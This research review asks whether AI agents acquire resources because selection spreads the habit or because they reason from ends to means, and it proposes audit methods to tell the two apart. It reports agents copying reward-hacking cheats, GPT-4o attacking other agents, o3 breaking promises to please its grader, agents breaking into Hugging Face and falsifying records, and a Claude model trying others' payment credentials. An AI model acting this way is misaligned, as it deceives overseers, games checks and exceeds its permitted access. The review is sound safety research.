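*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

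One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit per token, a small chunk of text that a model writes. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the language model wrote a variation of that survivor's prompt for the new agent.

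The break-even point was therefore 80% accuracy in the accuracy market and 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent was right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so it would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. None of the agents knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan to survive.

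The table gives averages over ten runs. The neutral condition had no money, and chance alone determined which agents left and which prompts the model rewrote.

| | Correct answers, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market neither rewarded nor penalised it. Models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, and accuracy correlated with token use at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Prompts that discouraged written working saved money and spread, including one that began "You are a silent calculator". The loss of accuracy was a side effect, like trait hitchhiking in training, but it happened without any change to the model.

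The token market met all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection by design. The agents' survival depended on money, but they had no way to seek more of it and could spend it only on their own answers. Thrift, which is nearly the opposite of resource acquisition, spread among them.

The result probably carries over best to services whose customers can't check the work. A translation agent that was wrong 90% of the time would soon lose any customer who could read both languages. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, and their agents never traded or communicated with one another.

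### What happens without selection

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, so selection can't be credited with the whole rise. The rise in the neutral condition could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, or the language model may tend to write more careful prompts whenever it rewrites one. The accuracy market finished only 27 points ahead of the neutral condition.

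Pilgrim and colleagues say selection caused that lead, as well as both declines in the token market. They don't say the same of the longer answers in the accuracy market, because 443 tokens wasn't significantly more than the control's 383. The neutral condition gives a rough estimate of the transmission part of the Price equation, which here is the change caused by rewriting prompts. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) likewise removes selection to isolate the bias of language models that rewrite computer programs.

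Repeating an experiment can't replace this control. In Hidenori Tanaka's *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), GPT-4o agents talked in pairs until they all agreed on a name for something, either "Dog" or "Cat". With eight agents, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, a weak bias made "Cat" win consistently. A result that looks like selection may therefore be due to chance if it comes from one run of a small population, or to a bias even if it recurs in every run of a large one.

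In an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a donation game for ten generations. The top half survived each time and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the design couldn't rule out a bias in how the models wrote new strategies as the cause of these trends.

Family trees provide further evidence of selection in the token market. All the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the market's ten runs, but in none of the runs in the neutral condition, even though about two agents left per round in both conditions.

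### When wealth decides who gets copied

Wealth has a larger role in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026). At each step of a task, agents whose instructions fit the situation bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task. An agent can therefore profit by solving the problem or by leaving it in a state from which another agent will pay to continue.

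Every agent also pays rent, and the program deletes any agent with negative wealth. It creates new agents by either varying the prompts of the richest agents or correcting the prompts of bankrupt ones.

This setup directly rewards acquiring wealth, but it was mostly skill at the task that spread. A population of agents that could each write only short answers began at 15.9% on a mathematics test. After training, its best run reached 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without that restriction. But the population's average across runs was 43.9%, below the single agent's score.

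Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with every tool would take over from specialists with one tool each. On financial research tasks, the generalist type multiplied briefly, then shrank back to one agent, while some specialist types grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's broad instructions were less precise than the specialists' narrow ones. Its extra tools would help with many possible goals, but they didn't make its type fitter.

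The experiment has no neutral control, meaning a run in which agents are deleted and parents chosen at random. Qi and colleagues did remove parts of the system. Average accuracy on the financial tasks fell from 52.5% to 33.5% without copies of the richest agents, and fell further, to 26.0%, without corrected versions of failed agents. Deliberate revision may therefore have contributed as much as selection did, and only a neutral control could properly separate their effects.

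In real markets, agents might also get rich by stealing, deceiving customers or hoarding money. The auction rules prevented stealing, and the rent discouraged hoarding. The result is encouraging for markets where agents can earn money only by being useful, but it is little evidence about markets where they can earn it in other ways.

### Users who copy whoever earns more

The simulation by Willis and colleagues comes closer to selection for taking resources, because users imitate peers whose assistants earn more. Each of its 512 users has one of three language models and one of two attitudes, Selfish or Collective. Each model wrote strategies for both attitudes in advance and turned them into code, so the assistants follow fixed programs.

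The agents play three games of 20 rounds. In the first, players can contribute to a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally. In the second, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. A greedy player takes twice as much per round as a restrained one, but a single round in which everyone is greedy destroys the stock for good.

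After each generation of games, every user looks at one other user at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is:

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The gap is how much more the peer earned than the user, as a fraction of the possible range, and β sets the strength of selection. With β = 1, the value in the main experiment, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time. If the peer earned more by a tenth of the range, the probability rises only to 52.5%. Small random changes of model and attitude keep the population varied.

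Willis and colleagues ran this 100 times for each game and group size, with each run lasting 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
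| Shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The study did not include a neutral run, in which payoffs make no difference. In such a run, random changes would favour neither attitude, so the long-run average would be 50% Collective. Compared with this baseline, selection strongly favoured Selfish users in groups of 64 and had little overall effect on attitudes in the shared-stock game with groups of four.

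Group size matters partly because it changes the payoffs. In the shared-fund game, a contributor gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of Collective users, who then do well together. If half the users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four is all Collective, but almost no group of 64 is. Similarly, Strict outgrew Lax because it had few keepers to drain its pool.

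In the shared-stock game, an agent's payoff is whatever it takes from the pool, so the game directly rewards acquiring resources. The greedy type spreads because it earns more than its neighbours, even as the total shrinks. But the researchers supplied the two attitudes, so the study doesn't show that assistants would become greedy without being told to.

The simulation also assumes that users can see one another's earnings and leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Those omissions matter most for the choice of model, since businesses seldom change provider. But rewording an assistant's instructions takes almost no effort, so attitudes could spread faster than models. Willis and colleagues suggest that reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do could help large groups cooperate.

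Competition for a scarce resource can lead to bad outcomes even if no agents are copied. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource with limited capacity. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, groups of varied agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that acted at random.

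When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet the best-placed agents won 84.2% of rounds. Holding back during an overload counted as a win, so those agents must have won most of their rounds by not using the resource. The agents didn't reproduce in this experiment, so selection can't explain either result.

### Attack, share or reproduce

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents more freedom. Their simulation resembles Sugarscape, a model of creatures that gather food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and finding an energy source provides 50. An agent can share energy, kill another agent and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. It dies when its energy runs out.

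The prompt gave the agents no goal, but it mentioned death and the option of killing for energy. When energy was plentiful, agents using GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Some reproduced as soon as they could, while others first saved much more energy than they needed.

In a separate test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model.

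Adding a sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami think this may mean the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop fits at least as well with Boudry's view that models continue whatever story the prompt suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. Three of the larger models went in every time, while GPT-4o complied in 33.3% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. But even an agent that cares only about the treasure has a reason to avoid the poison if it expects to die before reaching the treasure.

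In this world, an agent's energy affected how many offspring it had, so acquiring resources directly affected reproduction. Selection also requires heredity, but all agents in a run received the same standing instructions, and Masumori and Ikegami don't show that the offspring of savers were also savers. Their results therefore show how individual models behave under pressure, but not that attacking or saving would spread. To test that, they could put several models on one grid and let offspring keep the parent's model.

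### Cheating that agents learn from one another

A habit can also spread among agents that never reproduce. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report the task if it was impossible.

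In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

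Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings.

Heredity came from the agents' own imitation. Some variation arose without intervention, when teams began cheating without an example. They did so mostly because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In most of the experiments, though, Vaid planted the first cheat. If we treat the behaviour as the thing being copied, a cheat marked as accepted was fitter than the same cheat marked as rejected. If we count agents instead, the increase in cheating belongs to the transmission part of the Price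 equation, because the agents changed their behaviour and none multiplied.

The habit of cheating did not reliably carry over to a second problem. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

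Cheating earned the agents approval but no money or computing power. The experiment is still relevant to the translation market, because agents that could see one another's accounts might copy a profitable spending habit as quickly as these agents copied cheating. To compound over months, the habit would have to persist across new tasks and conversations better than cheating did here.

### Replicators and thresholds in theory

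In the experiments so far, the researchers' software created every new agent. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) studied 1,000 tiny networks that copied their own genetic codes over 6,000 generations. Mutations arose from the networks' copying errors, so the researchers didn't have to add them. A network's number of offspring depended on how well it recognised handwritten digits, not on resources.

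*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) extends this idea to small language models and draws some general conclusions. A model that copies itself perfectly can multiply but can't evolve, because its descendants never vary. If copies contain errors, selection can improve the traits it acts on, while other traits drift randomly. Selection also tends to reduce copying errors, and a language model could in principle eliminate its own, which would end its evolution.

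Hintze's models didn't evolve to use more computing power. In a population where each model had the same fixed budget, selection mainly favoured accurate copying. In a lineage selected partly for using less computing power, the amount needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. When selection rewarded speed alone, a broken variant that couldn't produce working offspring took over, and the population died out. Hintze considers it technically and economically infeasible, for now, for large language models to replicate by teaching their offspring.

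Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask instead when a population of uncontrolled agents would grow at all. In their model, the agents make joint attempts to gain the resources for more agents. The population grows if:

κ × p(N) > μ

Here p(N) is the chance that an attempt by N agents succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the meantime. If collaboration makes p rise with N, a small population can die out while a larger one of equally capable agents grows.

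In one illustration with invented numbers, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% to keep up with losses. The threshold is then about 463 agents. Halving the assumed benefit of collaboration raises it to about 13,400, so the threshold is very sensitive to a quantity nobody has measured for this kind of task. The model also assumes that resources don't run out and that larger groups aren't easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka say it doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

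In this model, resource acquisition drives growth by assumption, but there is no selection because the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows.

### The combination nobody has tested

| Study | Did differences pass on? | What made a type or habit spread | Did taking more resources help directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes, in rewritten prompts | Profit from accurate or short answers | No, agents could only earn more or spend less by how they answered |
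| Qi and colleagues | Yes, in rewritten prompts | Wealth from rewards and other agents' bids | Yes, but only through useful work |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes, as a choice of model and attitude | Users copying higher earners | Yes, in the shared-stock game |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Not shown | Energy for survival and offspring | Yes |
| Vaid | Yes, by imitation, but weakly across tasks | Seeing a cheat, especially an accepted one | No |
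| Hintze | Yes, through imperfect copies | Accurate or cheap copying, or success at a set task | No, budgets were fixed |

None of these studies reproduces the central feature of the translation market, which is an inherited difference in what agents do with their earnings. Masumori and Ikegami's agents could save energy or spend it on offspring, but there is no evidence that offspring inherited this preference. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents inherited their instructions but could not invest their profits. If these agents could buy computing power for later rounds, and inherited different instructions about how much to buy, a neutral control could show whether selection favoured the bigger spenders.

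## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart?

Suppose an auditor of the translation market finds that the average agent holds twice as much computing power as it did a year ago. The agents may have worked out that spare capacity would help them, or those that happened to save more may have outgrown the others. Both explanations predict the increase, so the auditor needs evidence that only one of them predicts.

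Both explanations may be partly right, so the auditor is trying to find out how much of the increase comes from selection among agents and how much comes from means-end reasoning, in which an agent takes a resource because it expects to use it for something.

### Six signatures

| Question | If agents reason from ends to means | If selection spread the habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does acquisition appear? | As soon as an agent sees that resources would help | Over many rounds of copying or growth |
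| What if the agent learns that resources are useless for its task? | It stops acquiring them | It carries on |
| What if chance decides which agents stay and multiply? | Acquisition rises anyway | The rise disappears |
| Does the habit follow descent? | No, agents in the same situation act alike | Yes, agents resemble their relatives |
| What if acquisition stops paying? | Agents stop once they notice | Agents continue until others displace them |
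| What reasons do agents give? | The use they have for the resource | Possibly none |

If 600 of the 1,000 agents buy spare computing power on the first day somebody offers it cheaply, selection in the market can't explain the purchases, since no agent has had time to outgrow another. A slow rise in the share of agents that buy could come either from selection or from agents working out one by one that the purchase is worthwhile.

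The most direct way to test for means-end reasoning is to change what the resource is useful for. The auditor could tell some agents, truthfully, that spare computing power expires when the current job ends. Agents that buy it as a means should then buy only what the job needs. But agents might also buy less because they take the message as a hint not to buy. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two conditions that both permit a shortcut, which helps in only one of them. An agent that keeps buying may be following a habit, but it may instead have a goal that extends beyond the job.

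Researchers can test the selection explanation by replacing agents at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their neutral condition. If resource acquisition rises just as much when chance decides which agents stay and which are copied, selection isn't responsible. If the rise disappears, the habit couldn't have spread without selection, but it may still have started because agents reasoned that resources would serve their goals.

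Records of which agents were copied from which would also help tell the two explanations apart. If agents reason about their job, two that do the same job under the same instructions should make similar choices, even if they have different ancestors. If they inherited their habits, each should act more like its own relatives. An auditor should compare relatives that work for different owners, because one owner's agents often share instructions as well as ancestry. The success of a single family is weak evidence of selection, because a family can also grow by chance. In the neutral runs by Pilgrim and colleagues, which had no selection, the largest family grew from 5% of the agents to an average of 32%.

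The explanations also differ about what happens when acquisition is no longer profitable. Suppose the fast agents hold 90% of the computing power when they lose their customers and stop growing, while the slow agents still grow by 5% a month. If the fast agents reason about their spending, they can change it at once, but if it is a fixed habit, selection will take about 45 months to bring their share down to half.

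An agent's stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect but the least reliable, because the agent can leave out its real reasons or give reasons that had no effect on what it did.

### Shortcuts that agents take when they need them

Some tests only ask a model to respond to a scenario. InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) has 76 such scenarios. A second model judges whether each response contains reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown, hacking computers, running extra copies of itself or deceiving people.

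In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the test to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, from successive stages of its training. After the model had learned from example answers, the judge flagged 25% of its responses. The share rose to 38% after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. By the end of training, the share had fallen to 12%.

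A simple version of the optimality argument predicts an increase as the model became more capable, so the fall counts somewhat against it. But the scenarios supplied the goals, and the model had no resources to gain. The rise and fall could also be side effects of selection among responses, so the result fits both explanations. The peak is uncertain too, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that stage, compared with 88% at the end. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to think at greater length might have run out of room before reaching a plan.

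Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents real tools in a simulated workplace. In one of seven tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and can either ask for more money through the official procedure or take another team's credits without approval. In a second task, it can submit a computing job under somebody else's account, which has a larger allowance. Ten models completed every task three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. The models took such shortcuts in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those.

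Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points (33 more cases in 210 runs). Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents seem to have been pursuing the task rather than accumulating resources. An agent that wanted spare credits for general use would have had the same reason to take them when the official route was open, but most agents used that route when they could.

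The agents took more shortcuts when only a shortcut would work, which is also evidence of means-end reasoning. But it doesn't show where that tendency came from. Training may have rewarded models for finishing tasks when the obvious route failed, and selection among responses would then have produced a model that looks for other means.

### A model that acts on what its grader rewards

The clearest evidence that both processes can be at work comes from OpenAI's model o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the model saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward.

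Researchers trained two copies of the same version of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Late in the run, the copy whose documents implied that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

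The late model's behaviour therefore depended on what it believed would earn reward, as means-end reasoning predicts. This sensitivity grew during training, which is itself a selection process. In a broader set of coding tests, the grader's preferences also tended to gain influence, while the influence of other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. So the model hadn't simply become more willing to do whatever documents suggested.

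The study doesn't show whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to something else. It also doesn't measure resource acquisition, because an agent can't save a grader's approval and use it later. But researchers could apply the method to resource acquisition by training one copy of a model to believe that spare computing power will be useful after the current task and another to believe that it will be worthless. That might work better than telling the model so in a prompt, because models sometimes recognise such messages as tests and choose whatever they think the tester wants.

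### The break-ins of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence of their reasons than agents in most experiments do. OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit weaknesses in software, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 of their transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make an automated scorer pass them anyway.

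METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
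| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong, but the labels suggest that most of the agents sought access in order to pass their tests. The credentials in the third row are resources in the full sense because an agent can use them for many purposes.

The timing also favours means-end reasoning, because selection had no time to act on the agents. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents exchanging messages to over 90% on the day one of them found a way in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and OpenAI, not the agents' success, determined how many there were. However, techniques did spread by copying. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and about 7% of the agents METR studied falsified records using methods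 that others had posted. Selection could have acted on those techniques.

One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. We would expect this from an agent that sought access as a means to an end, but the transcript ends soon afterwards, so the coordinator may just have run out of budget. The evidence against accumulation is also incomplete. Near the end of the period, agents obtained administrator credentials for part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and METR doesn't know whether they used them.

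Some agents also risked ending their own runs to gather information for the rest. Most of them probably expected to gain little by continuing, since they believed they could no longer pass. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that valued its own survival above all else wouldn't take that risk. Their willingness to help could have come from training, because OpenAI had taught its agents to collaborate in certain settings.

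In September 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had given them access. Each model was working alone, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account, but the services it tried required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that didn't require one and continued the task. The search for money was a short part of a run of nearly 1,900 actions. This is resource acquisition as a means to an end, and there is no sign that the model sought money for any other purpose.

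Another model continued its attack after the computer it was supposed to break into had shut down. Anthropic replayed the run from shortly after that point, changing the instructions only to let the model end the task without penalty if the test had failed. The model quit within four turns in every replay. If it had wanted access or continued operation for their own sake, it would have had a reason to stay.

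Some of the persistence in these incidents doesn't look like reasoning. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues because it has already started. Behaviour can therefore continue after the reason for it has gone, even within a single run and without any inheritance from earlier agents.

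The same investigation shows that stated reasons can mislead. At one point in the run, clearer evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. Anthropic had first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but later decided that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said.

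### Other causes of the same signatures

If a deployed agent buys computing power at its first opportunity, selection in the market can't explain the behaviour, but selection during training still could, because reinforcement learning may have strengthened the habit. Researchers can trace a behaviour back through training by testing saved versions of a model, as Højmark and colleagues did. Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, could then help identify the cause.

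Imitation can also look like means-end reasoning. A model that collects money because characters in its training text usually do may also explain the choice sensibly, because people usually would. To check for this, researchers could invent a voucher that has no such associations, let the agent learn from the rules what it buys, and offer it alongside money that buys nothing. An agent that works out what is useful should collect the vouchers, whereas one that imitates familiar stories should prefer the money.

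A prompt can suggest a goal that its writer didn't intend. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mention experiments in which models frequently sabotaged their own shutdown during simple mathematics tasks. A later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also report that rates of scheming are low in realistic scenarios but can change a lot when a prompt encourages the agent to act independently. In their own tests, the pressure on the agent comes mainly from the deadlines, documents and budgets it finds in its workplace.

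In the Hugging Face incident, messages from other agents also worked as prompts. An agent that joined after receiving an assignment may have been following what it took to be an instruction, but METR's classification would still record whatever use the agent mentioned for the access.

### A study of deployed agents

A platform that hosts agents for many small firms could run most of these tests on ordinary work. Incident reports wouldn't be enough. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour and investigate which motives caused them and how training produced those motives. This would help explain individual cases, but a log of misbehaviour leaves out the agents that had the same opportunity and did nothing. The platform would have to keep records on every agent:

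| Data | What to record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Each agent's parent, and every change to its model, prompt, memory, tools and settings, with who made it | Inherited habits from new ones |
| Resources held | Money, computing power, data and access, measured weekly, with how much the agent used | Working capital from hoarding |
| Replacement | When each agent started, stopped or was the source of a copy, who decided this, and why | Selection from chance |
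| Opportunities | Each chance to acquire a resource, and what the agent knew about its use | Restraint from lack of opportunity |

Rana and Singh propose records of descent that also cover tool libraries and deployment settings, as well as independent logs of high-risk actions. The Hugging Face agents' interest in falsifying their transcripts is a good reason to keep such logs where agents can't reach them.

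For the first few months, the platform would only observe. Suppose the average agent begins by spending 10% of its income on spare computing power. At the end of this period, the researchers average those starting figures again, counting each agent once for every descendant it has, including itself if it is still running. If the new average is 14%, selection has added four percentage points. If the agents now running actually spend 16%, the other two points come from changes within lineages. This method applies the Price equation to ordinary business records. The researchers should repeat the calculation using units of computing power instead of agents, because a few large agents could hold most of the computing power.

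Means-end reasoning could account for some of the two points of change within lineages, but so could imitation, edits by owners and updates to the underlying model. The lineage records would identify most of the edits and updates. To isolate reasoning, the platform could pick a random half of the agents, make their spare computing power expire at the end of each job and tell them so, while leaving all agents equally free to buy it.

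Observation alone wouldn't show that saving makes agents grow, because careful owners might both choose high savings and find more customers. Soubki and colleagues describe an experiment that dealt with a similar problem. In 1982, Andersson glued extra feathers onto the tails of some male widowbirds and shortened the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, so tail length itself made a difference. The platform could likewise assign savings rates at random among owners who agree to take part, with a limit on what any agent may spend.

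This needn't take as long as the translation market did. If each group starts with half of the computing power and the growth rates are again 10% and 5% a month, the faster-growing group will hold 64% of the total after a year. Luck will also affect each agent's growth. If an agent one standard deviation above average grows to 2.7 times the size of a typical agent with the same setting, a trial with 50 agents in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference in growth between the groups. The groups should serve separate customers, since otherwise one might grow only by taking business from the other.

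In part of the trial, the platform would choose at random which agents to replace and which to copy, at the same rate as elsewhere. It would also have to give these agents equal amounts of new computing power. Otherwise, the savers could still outgrow the others without being copied more often.

Finally, the platform could stop selling extra work to agents with spare capacity and tell all of them about the change. If purchases fall within days in every lineage, most of the agents were probably buying for a reason. If purchases fall only as owners replace the agents that make them, the agents were probably following an inherited habit.
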